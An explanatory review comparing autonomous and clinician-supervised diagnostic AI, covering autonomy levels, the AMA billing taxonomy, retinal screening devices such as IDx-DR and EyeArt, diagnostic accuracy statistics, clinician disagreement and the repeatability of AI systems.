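# Autonomous and clinician-supervised AI in medical diagnosis: reproducibility, accuracy and accountability

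## What do "autonomous" and "supervised" mean for a medical diagnosis?

In medical diagnosis, autonomous AI is software whose result takes effect before any clinician has interpreted the patient's data or approved the result. With clinician-supervised AI, the result takes effect only after a clinician has reviewed it. Most of these systems analyze images, such as photographs of the retina, mammograms and chest X-rays. More recently, language models (programs that read and generate text) have begun to propose diagnoses from whole written case histories. Comparing autonomous AI, supervised AI and clinicians working alone requires asking how consistent and accurate each is, and who is accountable for its errors.

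Medical bodies have mostly assumed that a supervising doctor makes AI safer. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should support a physician's judgement and not displace it. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued in JAMA that supervision may sometimes make the result worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of their essay, notes that two of the four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. Testing either view requires knowing what the supervising clinician does, since "supervised" covers quite different jobs.

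### Who decides, and when

At one end of the range, the clinician works without software, as when a radiologist looks at an X-ray and writes the report. Slightly further along, software makes a suggestion and the clinician decides. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis of automated medical decisions, gives the example of a tool that labels a photograph of a skin lesion benign or malignant. The doctor also looks at the photograph and takes the label into account when making the diagnosis.

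The clinician's job changes when the software drafts each result for the clinician to approve or reject. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places such software at an "advisory" level, where nothing happens until the dentist explicitly agrees. A clinician sees every case whether the software suggests or drafts, but a doctor approving a draft starts from a finished answer, whereas one weighing a suggestion can start from the patient's data. This may well change how carefully the doctor examines the case.

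Partially autonomous AI decides some cases alone and sends the rest to clinicians. It may send a case because its confidence is too low, which is called deferral, or because the image looks abnormal. A cleared case is an image that the AI labels normal and no clinician then reads. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* sets out a scale for radiology reports in which the radiologist does less at each level. At the lowest level, the radiologist supervises everything the software does. Higher up, the software separates normal from abnormal examinations and the radiologist oversees the abnormal ones. Above that, the radiologist approves only complex cases, and at the top level validates nothing.

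Clinicians can also check all or a sample of the results after they have taken effect. A system with only these later checks is still autonomous, as is one with no checks, because the patient goes home with the result before any clinician has reviewed it. The sooner the check happens, the more it can protect that patient. A check the same evening may lead to a phone call, whereas an audit at the end of the year mostly helps later patients.

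| Arrangement | When a clinician reviews the case | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | Throughout | No AI |
| AI suggests, clinician decides | Before the result takes effect, with the patient's data as the starting point | Clinician-supervised |
| Clinician approves each AI result | Before the result takes effect, with the AI's answer as the starting point | Clinician-supervised |
| AI decides some cases, defers others | Before the result takes effect, for the deferred cases only | Partially autonomous |
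| AI decides, clinicians check afterwards | After the result has taken effect, for all cases or a sample | Autonomous, with after-the-fact review |
| AI decides alone | Never | Autonomous |

"Autonomous" and "supervised" describe how a diagnostic program is used, not the program itself. One hospital could use a chest X-ray program to mark suspicious spots for its radiologists, while another, where the law allows it, could use the same program to clear normal films without a radiologist. An accuracy figure from the first hospital would be of little use in judging the second.

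### The coding taxonomy of the American Medical Association

Much of the official vocabulary in the United States comes from billing. American doctors and insurers record and pay for care using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a set of codes that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The codes describe physicians' work, so software that did some of this work had no obvious place among them. An AMA working group wrote a taxonomy to fill the gap, and it took effect in January 2022. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the group's reasoning. One of the affiliations listed on the paper is Digital Diagnostics, which makes a retinal device that the taxonomy classes as autonomous.

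The AMA's panel revised the definitions in May 2026. The current text, *CPT Appendix S*, has three categories of software. *Assistive* software supplies clinically relevant data but derives no score or classification from them and draws no conclusion. *Augmentative* software derives a new quantity or category that helps to manage the patient, but leaves the conclusion to someone else. *Autonomous* software derives such quantities and also generates a clinically meaningful interpretation, with no physician involved at the time. An earlier edition, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), lists an estimate of blood flow through a narrowed coronary artery as an example of augmentative software. Its example of an autonomous service is retinal imaging.

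In February 2022, the panel replaced the word "automated" with "autonomous" in the code for retinal imaging. To Frank and colleagues, "automated" suggests only that a program saves effort, for example by measuring volumes on every chest scan whether or not the patient needs it. An autonomous service involves a clinical conclusion about one person.

Within the autonomous category there are three levels:

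- Level I: the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of action, and a physician has to use judgement to implement or reject it.
- Level II: the software recommends management, and a physician gets a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens, for instance through an alert.
- Level III: the software starts the action itself, which continues unless a physician steps in. Physicians review its performance, typically over many such actions.

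So the AMA uses "autonomous" more broadly than the table does. Its billing code classes a Level I system as autonomous even if the diagnosis needs a doctor's approval, which the table would call clinician-supervised. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group, said in the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* that autonomous devices would remain under the judgement of "the prudent physician". That is hard to reconcile with a device marketed on the basis that no physician reads the image, unless "judgement" means deciding what to do next. Readers who see "autonomous" in an American document should therefore check whether anyone had to approve the diagnosis.

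According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel revised the taxonomy partly because physicians wanted clearer guidance on when they had to interpret an output themselves and when it could stand alone. The code set had one AI code in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43 under the taxonomy. *Defining autonomy in medical AI* instead proposes levels that depend on risk.

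### One patient, two eye examinations

Suppose a woman of 58 has just learned that she has type 2 diabetes. High blood sugar can damage the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage is called diabetic retinopathy, and she could have a serious form of it without noticing. The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) recommends that an ophthalmologist or optometrist examine her eyes at the time of the diagnosis.

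She makes an appointment for the specialist's examination and travels to an eye clinic, where someone puts drops in her eyes to widen the pupils. The specialist then looks at each retina through a slit lamp (a microscope with a narrow beam of light) and a strong lens, judges whether there is retinopathy and how severe it is, and may also notice a cataract or signs of glaucoma. The same specialist tells her what the findings mean and arranges treatment or the next visit.

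The autonomous test can take place where she already goes for her diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how IDx-DR, the first such eye device it authorised, works in a decision summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. A clinic worker checks that she is eligible for the test, which is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The worker, who may never have photographed an eye before a four-hour training course, takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision. Software on a remote server first checks whether the pictures are good enough. If not, it prompts the worker to retake them, using drops if her pupils are too small. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*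 reports that the photography takes about ten minutes and the result follows in under a minute.

The patient gets one of two results, which ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) reproduces. Either the device has detected more than mild retinopathy and she should see an eye care professional, or the result is negative and she should "rescreen in 12 months". If the pictures remain unusable, she gets no result. In the clinics that *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* describes, a case is ungradable after three failed attempts. Under the FDA's summary, the clinic must retest such a patient at once or send her to an eye care provider, because whatever blocks the view may itself be disease.

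The AI replaces only the human reading of the retina. A person still orders the test, keeps the patient still in front of the camera, reads the output and tells her the result. The FDA warns that physicians should review the results, but the arrangement counts as autonomous because her family doctor reviews a line of text and doesn't need to look at the photographs. Someone also has to make the referral, and she has to keep the appointment. An accurate result won't help her if the clinic loses the referral.

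A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who examines her eyes and finds nothing, but after a false all-clear nobody examines them until her next test. The FDA treated the false all-clear as the device's main risk and accepted it partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings could still catch it. That argument would be much weaker for a fast-moving disease.

The photograph test also covers less than a specialist's examination. It checks only for diabetic eye disease, and the FDA warns patients in its summary not to rely on it for glaucoma or any other condition. The American Diabetes Association accepts FDA-approved AI programs as an appropriate way to screen, but writes in the same chapter that retinal photographs do not replace a comprehensive examination with dilated pupils. The two statements are consistent if the AI test is used to find patients who need to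 see a specialist soon. Neither specifies how often a patient with negative AI results still needs the full examination to check for other conditions.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers judge whether a test is right by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth. Reference standards vary in quality. In the FDA trial of IDx-DR, a professional photographer took an additional, wider set of pictures with a different camera, along with a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three trained readers then graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the device's result. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, a study of another AI system in Quebec, used a single ophthalmologist's judgement for each patient. The 28 ophthalmologists involved received no special training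 in grading. In a study designed this way, any disagreement between the AI and the ophthalmologist counts as an AI error, even if the ophthalmologist was wrong.

Given a reference standard, four numbers describe a yes-or-no test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. In an invented example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of the 100 people with the disease and clears 810 of the 900 without it.

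| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A patient wants to know how likely her own result is to be correct. For a positive result, this probability is called the positive predictive value, and here it is 90/180, or 50%. Half of the people who test positive are healthy, even though the test is correct for 90% of people with the condition and 90% of those without it, because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one. For a negative result, the probability is called the negative predictive value, and here it is 810/820, or about 99%.

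Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had it, the same test would flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 8%. If 500 had it, the value would be 90%. Researchers often recruit people at high risk to get enough cases to study. The IDx-DR trial did this for part of its enrolment by seeking out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. The predictive values from such a trial will differ in an ordinary clinic, even if the device performs just as well.

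Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. Most AI systems compute a score and classify a result as positive if the score is above some threshold. A manufacturer can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms, so either number means little without the other.

Some patients get no result from the system, and studies commonly leave them out when calculating accuracy. The share who do get a result is called imageability. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people with the disease have unusable photographs, and that the test flags 90% of the other 90, so it finds 81 of the 100. If the clinic also refers everyone without a usable photograph, 91 reach a specialist, compared with 81 if it sends them home.

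### Comparing two methods

Some trials only measure whether a test meets fixed thresholds. The IDx-DR trial used thresholds of 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, set in advance. Passing such a trial does not show whether a device performs better or worse than a local optometrist.

Researchers comparing AI with clinicians often choose a noninferiority design, which aims to show only that the new method is not worse by more than a margin they fix beforehand. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity, and the AI comes out 1 point below the clinicians. The researchers then look at the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fits the data reasonably well. If it runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the AI is noninferior, because even the worst plausible case lies inside the margin. If it runs from 7 points worse to 5 points better, the trial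 is inconclusive. The second trial would also have found "no significant difference". People sometimes mistake that result for proof that two methods are equally good, although a small enough trial will nearly always produce it.

Choosing the margin is a value judgement. A margin of five percentage points of sensitivity allows up to five more missed cases for every hundred people with the disease. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed case does and on the benefits gained in exchange, such as shorter waits or screening for people who had none. A carelessly run study can make a method more likely to pass, because errors in the reference standard or mixed-up records tend to hide the difference between a good test and a mediocre one.

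A paired design applies both methods to the same patients. Suppose an AI system and a clinician each examine the same 100 people with a disease:

| | Clinician finds it | Clinician misses it |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds it | 84 | 6 |
| AI misses it | 4 | 6 |

Of the 100 people with the disease, the AI found 90 and the clinician found 88. The difference comes entirely from the ten people they disagreed about. The other 90 were equally easy or equally hard for both, so they add little noise to the comparison. If the AI and the clinician had seen separate groups of patients, one group might by chance have contained more of the hard cases. Measuring the 2-point difference as precisely would then take almost 200 people with the disease in each group, or nearly 400 instead of 100. The table also shows that only 6 people were missed by both, which is useful to know before combining the AI and the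 clinician.

A paired comparison is fair only if neither examiner knows the other's answer. The photographer in the IDx-DR trial did not know the device's output, and in the Quebec study neither the patients nor the eye doctors did. The time between the two examinations also matters. Patients in the IDx-DR trial had both sets of images taken at the same visit, whereas the Quebec patients saw the ophthalmologist within a month. A paired design cannot show how patients fare afterwards under each method, because every patient has had both. To find that out, researchers have to assign patients or clinics to one method at random.

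### Measuring agreement

A test can also give different results for the same patient. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the test is repeated under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement when the operator, device or site changes. To measure both for IDx-DR, its maker had 24 people go through the whole procedure ten times each, with three operators and two cameras. This included the variation between photographs, which running the software ten times on the same stored picture would have missed. The corresponding problem among clinicians is inter-examiner variability, the disagreement between those who judge the same patient, image or slide.

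The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two examiners agree. It flatters them when the disease is rare, because two people who both say "healthy" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they never look. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each examiner says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two examiners judge 100 patients:

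| | B says disease | B says no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says disease | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A says no disease | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 patients, so pₒ is 0.90. Each says "disease" 15% of the time. They would both say "disease" by chance in 0.15 × 0.15 of cases and both say "no disease" by chance in 0.85 × 0.85, so pₑ = 0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

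Kappa also depends on how common the disease is among the patients examined. If the same two examiners had seen a group in which half the patients were ill, and had agreed on 45 ill and 45 healthy, the observed agreement would again be 90%, but pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.8. So a kappa from a specialist clinic and one from a screening programme are not directly comparable. For diseases with several grades of severity, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between "none" and "severe".

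Diagnoses can be consistent without being correct. A program that labelled everybody healthy would give the same answer every time, with any camera and any operator. In the invented population of 1,000, it would be right about the 900 healthy people and miss all 100 who have the disease. Inconsistency, however, does imply error. If two examiners give different answers to a yes-or-no question about a patient, exactly one of them is wrong, so two examiners who disagree about 10 patients in 100 must have made at least 10 errors in their 200 judgements. They may both be right or both be wrong about each of the other 90 patients, and further agreement would not show which.

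## How much do clinicians disagree about the same patient?

Clinicians who judge the same patient disagree for three main reasons. One clinician may be consistently stricter than another and so diagnose illness in more people. Two equally strict clinicians may give different weight to a particular feature, such as the outline of a lump. The same clinician may also judge an image differently on another day. A hospital can correct for a strict clinician by adjusting the threshold, and can even out day-to-day variation by collecting several readings, but clinicians who weigh features differently need to agree on criteria first. Most studies report only the total disagreement, so readers have to work out the causes themselves.

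### Strict and lenient examiners

In the English breast screening programme, two readers independently decide from each mammogram whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 401,682 women whose second reader had not seen the first reader's decision. The two readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens and 97.2% of later ones, when they usually had earlier mammograms for comparison. These percentages are high mostly because nearly all the women are healthy. At first screens, at least one reader wanted to recall 10,721 women, but both did for only 5,179 (48%).

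Readers disagree partly because some are stricter than others. At later screens, readers with low recall rates called back 4% of women or fewer, and those with high rates called back 7% or more. Recall rates also differ between departments. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance*, an audit of 6.8 million screening mammograms at 12 reading units, reports recall rates ranging from 3.8% to 9.3% at first screens in 2010. The units may have served somewhat different women, so the readers may not account for all of that range.

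The effect is easier to see in premature babies with retinopathy, whose retinal vessels can become wide and twisted. Doctors call the severe form "plus disease" and treat it promptly, but the vessels range from normal to severe with no natural break. *SmartPlus* attributes the wide variation among experts mainly to their different cut-points on this range. Two experts could rank the babies in the same order of severity and still treat different numbers. The software in that study therefore gives a continuous severity score instead of a category.

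### Different weight on the same features

Quinn and colleagues found that agreement between two readers was lowest when both had high recall rates. If strict readers differed from lenient ones only in their threshold, two equally strict readers would agree with each other. Instead, the strict readers seemed to be recalling different additional women, so they were responding either to different features or inconsistently to the same ones.

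*Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Readers in Contrast-Enhanced Harmonic Imaging Endoscopic Ultrasound Interpretation* (2026) compared readers' judgments of individual features in ultrasound examinations of 118 patients with a solid mass in the pancreas. One feature was washout, the way an injected contrast agent fades from the mass. The experts agreed on washout less often than chance would predict (kappa −0.217). The study attributes this to a systematic difference in how the senior readers classified washout, rather than random disagreement. Agreement across all readers was better on the most likely diagnosis, but still only fair. The readers presumably relied on other features to reach that diagnosis.

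### The same examiner on another day

Joann Elmore, a physician and researcher, once had a skin biopsy that received three independent readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience led to *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), in which 187 pathologists from ten US states each examined 48 biopsies of pigmented skin lesions, from a collection of 240. The researchers sorted the answers into five classes, from harmless moles (class I) to thicker invasive melanomas (class V). At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists judged the same glass slides again, without knowing they had seen them before.

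When pathologists read a slide a second time, they put it in a different class 33% of the time. Two different pathologists disagreed on 45% of slides, so most of the disagreement would have remained if the same person had read every slide twice.

Self-agreement was highest at the two ends of the scale, at 77% for class I and 83% for class V. It was 35% for class II, which includes moderately abnormal moles. Of 644 class II readings, 65 were changed to invasive melanoma at the second look. The suggested treatment for class II is to cut out a margin of less than 5 mm, compared with at least 1 cm for an invasive melanoma.

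*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists reread their own breast biopsy cases after six months. They gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign biopsies with atypia, abnormal-looking cells that raise the risk of cancer.

A numerical rule and recent practice seem to help pathologists score consistently. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026), pathologists on a worldwide training course estimated the share of tumour cells carrying PD-L1, a protein that guides the choice of immunotherapy. They scored the same samples on two days. In 4,441 comparisons, a pathologist's two scores fell on the same side of the 1% cut-off 95.9% of the time and on the same side of the 50% cut-off 91.4% of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, which is much less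 likely after eight months. Different pathologists agree with each other less often on the same task. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, pairs of pathologists from a group of three agreed on PD-L1 in 75% of comparisons.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The best-known figure on disagreement comes from *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015). In that study, 115 pathologists in eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a collection of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Their diagnoses matched the reference standard, a consensus of three specialists, in 75.3% of the 6,900 readings. DCIS in the table stands for ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts.

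| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* reports that many pathologists resented the suggestion that a quarter of their diagnoses might be wrong. They had a point, because atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4–10% of biopsies in practice. The participants also could not ask for more slides, special stains or a colleague's opinion, as they could at work.

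In the skin study, agreement with the expert panel was 52% in the test set. After correcting for the mix of cases in ordinary practice, where 83% of lesions belong to class I, Elmore and colleagues estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. Even so, they estimated that a panel would move 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses down to class I or II, but only 0.5% of class I and II diagnoses up to invasive melanoma.

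Agreement is much higher in other comparisons. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* pooled 24 studies. In nearly all of them, the same pathologist read each case once under the microscope and once on a screen. The two readings matched completely in 92% of cases, and matched apart from clinically trivial differences in 98.3%.

Estimates of what radiologists miss on chest X-rays vary even more. For *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* (2022), Kaviani, Kalra and colleagues collected 2,407 films from India and the United States that radiologists had reported as normal. Two chest radiologists searched every film for nine kinds of abnormality and found at least one on 342 films, or 14.2%. They judged that at least two-thirds of the missed findings had some clinical importance, although the paper's abstract and results give different counts.

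Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, found that radiologists' reports had missed a relevant abnormality in 0.1% of 25,104 films from two Dutch hospitals. AI software compared the films with their written reports and flagged 5,289 apparent discrepancies. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor spent about three seconds on each case and dismissed all but 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of these as relevant misses and rejected the other 12, seven of them because they were not sure the abnormality was there.

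Both numbers may be accurate, because the studies counted different things. Kaviani's radiologists looked closely at every film and recorded even minor scars, whereas the Dutch study could find only misses that the software had flagged, and counted only those likely to change a patient's care. The rate of harmful misses probably lies between the two. Topff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists disagreed on 1–3% of an ordinary mix of films.

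### Ophthalmologists and EyeArt on the same eyes

None of these figures shows how an autonomous system would have done on the same patients, but Lim, Regillo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared ophthalmologists with EyeArt, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. At least one author is affiliated with EyeArt's maker, Eyenuk. The data came from EyeArt's main trial, in which ophthalmologists also examined 521 patients at 10 of the 15 sites.

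A photographer first took two pictures of each eye for EyeArt, using dilating drops only if the program could not grade them. Every patient then had drops, and an ophthalmologist examined the retina and graded each eye, with access to the patient's eye history if there was one. Finally, a photographer took four stereoscopic pictures of each eye, covering more of the retina. Two graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin assessed these without knowing EyeArt's result, and a senior grader settled the larger differences. Their grade was the reference standard. "Disease" in the table means more than mild retinopathy.

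| | Eyes with disease found | Eyes without disease cleared |
|---|---|---|
| General ophthalmologists | 35 of 170 (20.6%) | 607 of 608 (99.8%) |
| EyeArt on the same eyes | 164 of 170 (96.5%) | 525 of 608 (86.3%) |
| Retina specialists | 22 of 37 (59.5%) | 182 of 184 (98.9%) |
| EyeArt on the same eyes | 36 of 37 (97.3%) | 162 of 184 (88.0%) |

EyeArt could not grade 26 eyes, 11 of which had disease. The table counts all 26 as positive because a clinic would refer such patients. If the 11 were counted as misses instead, EyeArt would still have detected 189 of 207 diseased eyes, or 91%.

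Part of the gap comes from differences in strictness. The retina specialists' errors were mostly cases of moderate retinopathy that they graded as mild, and none of the eyes they missed had sight-threatening retinopathy. The ophthalmologists raised three false alarms in total, compared with 90 from EyeArt (not counting ungradable eyes), and 44 of those 90 eyes had mild retinopathy.

Strictness alone cannot explain the general ophthalmologists' results, because 26 of the 134 diseased eyes they graded as negative had sight-threatening disease. Five of those 26 had the proliferative form, in which fragile new vessels grow. EyeArt graded no sight-threatening eye as negative. But two centres accounted for 90 of the 134 misses and 21 of the 26 sight-threatening cases, so the 20.6% figure may reflect those two centres more than ophthalmologists in general.

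An examination through the pupil can miss disease that a photograph shows. The ophthalmologist looks at a moving eye under a bright light, sees one part of the retina at a time, and has to remember the rest. Someone grading a photograph can enlarge it and look again. The smallest signs are the hardest to identify. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which examiners struggled to tell microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) from small bleeds. An eye with microaneurysms alone has mild retinopathy, so whether it counts as diseased can depend on how an examiner interprets a few red dots.

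A photographic reference standard may still favour a photographic test. If an ophthalmologist saw a lesion at the far edge of the retina, outside every photograph, it would count as a false alarm. That hardly mattered here, because there were only three false alarms. A more serious problem is that photographs are known to lead to higher grades than examinations do. If the reference grades are higher for that reason, a program trained on photographs will probably give higher grades too, and an ophthalmologist who calls the eye mild will be marked wrong.

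There are also reasons to trust the photographs. The reference pictures were different from the ones EyeArt used, and in one eye EyeArt missed a bleed that lay outside its two pictures. The grading scale comes from a large treatment trial that linked signs in photographs to later progression of the disease. Disagreement over the line between mild and moderate disease would not explain five missed eyes with proliferative retinopathy. EyeArt probably found more disease than these ophthalmologists, though by a smaller margin than the one in the table.

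### What medicine does about disagreement

Double reading is the most systematic remedy. Among the 401,682 women in the English data, the second reader flagged 418 whom the first had passed and who were diagnosed with cancer at that screen, at the next one or in between. That is about one for every 960 second readings. The second reader also flagged 5,948 women whom the first had passed and who had no such diagnosis. When readers disagree, arbitration decides whether to recall the woman. Assuming that every woman flagged by both readers was recalled, arbitration recalled slightly under a quarter of the split cases, so some of the 418 may not have benefited. The programme's guidelines also recommend pairing readers who recall many women with readers who recall few, but Quinn and colleagues note that this is difficult to organise in a busy unit.

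A consensus panel takes far more specialist time per case than a single reader. The three specialists in the breast study read all 240 biopsies separately and agreed unanimously on 180. They then held four full-day meetings to settle the rest, prepare teaching points and discuss the study's design. American women have about 1.6 million breast biopsies a year, so panels can review only a small share of them.

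Laboratories can instead reserve second opinions for doubtful cases. The pathologists in the breast study wanted one for 36% of their readings. They agreed with the panel on 63% of those readings and 82% of the others. Their doubts were informative, but this approach would have missed the 18% of other readings that the panel disagreed with. *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation* (2018) supports sending difficult skin cases to more experienced pathologists, who were more accurate, but does not show whether patients benefit.

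Existing grading scales are easy to adopt, but clinicians who use the same scale can still disagree. The pathologists in the skin study used an average of ten different diagnostic terms for the same slide. The five classes group together terms that call for similar treatment, yet two pathologists still agreed on the class only 55% of the time. Lung-RADS is a standard scale for nodules on lung cancer screening scans. *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 between a specialist hospital's readings and those of a chest radiologist, but only 0.30 between the specialist hospital's readings and those of smaller hospitals. All of them used the same scale, so consistent grading probably also requires shared training.

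### When the reference standard is a vote

Developers of diagnostic AI need a correct answer for every image, both to train the program and to score it. When experts disagree, developers usually settle the answer by vote or negotiation. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, researchers combined three pathologist readings of 405 breast tumours into consensus scores for training. Average agreement between readings was 97.3% for one hormone receptor but 74.8% for tumour grade, so the training scores for grade hid more disagreement. In *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer*, the pathologists all agreed on only 99 of 201 slides stained for the protein HER2, and they reached no consensus on three.

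A majority vote removes much of the random error. Suppose that three readers each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong, independently of each other. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them get the same case wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3%. But if all three learned to call a certain harmless pattern cancer, they will all vote for cancer when they see it, and a program trained on their answers will learn the same mistake.

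If the panel that sets such a standard is wrong about 5% of cases, a flawless program will score 95%, while one that copies the panel's mistakes will score 100%. Near the top of the range, a higher score may therefore reflect closer imitation of the panel rather than better diagnosis. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a study in which 15 pathologists, two of them trainees, graded 100 prostate biopsies. Their median kappa with a consensus of three experts was 0.82, and an AI system's was 0.85. The system agreed with the experts about as well as the pathologists did, but these figures don't show whose grades better predict which cancers will spread. Elmore and colleagues similarly concede that they had no evidence that their breast panel's classifications predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

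Whether the AI or the clinicians appear to be wrong can depend on whose judgment is used as the reference standard. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) tested EyeArt on 498 patients in the Canary Islands. Like the Quebec study, it treated ophthalmologists' assessments as correct by definition, whereas the American study scored the ophthalmologists too. EyeArt had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 93.5%, both higher than in the American study. The patients also differed, so the reference standard may not explain the whole change.

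The patient's later outcome is a firmer standard. Quinn and colleagues counted cancers that appeared up to and including the next screen, so a woman's cancer could count even if both readers had passed her mammogram. In England, the next screen is about three years later. A pathologist also has to confirm each cancer from a biopsy. Pathologists' readings are fairly reliable for invasive breast cancer, where 96% matched the panel's, but much less so for atypia, where 48% did.

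## Does an AI system give the same answer twice?

An AI program that reads images normally gives the same answer every time it runs on the same file. But a patient's result can change between visits if someone takes the picture differently or uses a different camera, or if the manufacturer has updated the program. Language models are even less consistent, because they can give different answers to exactly the same text.

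### The same file and a new photograph

*Deep learning-based automatic meibomian gland segmentation and morphology assessment in infrared meibography* describes a program that outlines the oil glands in infrared pictures of the eyelid. Two runs on the same pictures produced identical outlines, which is unsurprising because trained image software usually performs a fixed calculation on the pixels. When a human annotator outlined the same pictures twice, the kappa between the two attempts was 0.87 for upper eyelids and 0.83 for lower ones.

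Two photographs of the same eye differ slightly in focus, lighting and angle, so the software computes a slightly different score for each. This matters mostly for patients whose scores are near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and a new photograph moves the score by up to 0.05, a patient with a score of 0.90 will test positive every time, while one with 0.52 could get either result. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* found this pattern in repeated pictures from the same visit, where outputs differed most near the boundary between two classes. Its remedy was to run each model several times on each picture, with random parts of the network switched off, and average the results. This made most of the models more repeatable and usually more accurate.

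The maker of IDx-DR tested the software ten times on each of 24 people, half of whom had more than mild retinopathy, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces. The sessions were at least 15 minutes apart. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of pictures as too poor to analyze, and all five came from one person. Of the other 235 results, one differed from the rest for the same patient, so the agreement was 99.6%.

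That figure leaves out one kind of inconsistency, since the person with the five rejected sets sometimes got a result and sometimes didn't. The summary's count of 23 people with identical results on all ten occasions therefore cannot be quite right. The 235 results also came from only 24 people. The result changed for one of them, so the true share of such patients could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 20%.

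The makers of two other retinal systems ran similar studies. Innolitics' *EyeArt* reproduces the summary for the program that Lim and colleagues compared with ophthalmologists. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, describe that system in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. It needs only one picture per eye.

| System | People | Same operator | Different operators | Different cameras of the same model |
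|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 24 | 99.6% for all conditions together | | |
| EyeArt | 62 | 93.5–93.9% | 90.3% | – |
| AEYE-DS, desktop camera | 22 | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld camera | 21 | 99.2% | 95.1% | 96.8% |

The abstract of the AEYE-DS paper puts same-operator repeatability above 99% for both cameras, but the detailed results give 98.5% for the desktop one.

These percentages can't be used to rank the three products. EyeArt's figures count eyes, and a changed result in one eye may not change the patient's result. A study with more borderline patients will also find more disagreement. For example, different operators using EyeArt got the same answer for 90.3% of eyes when checking for more than mild retinopathy, but for 96.8% when checking for sight-threatening disease, probably because fewer eyes were close to the higher threshold.

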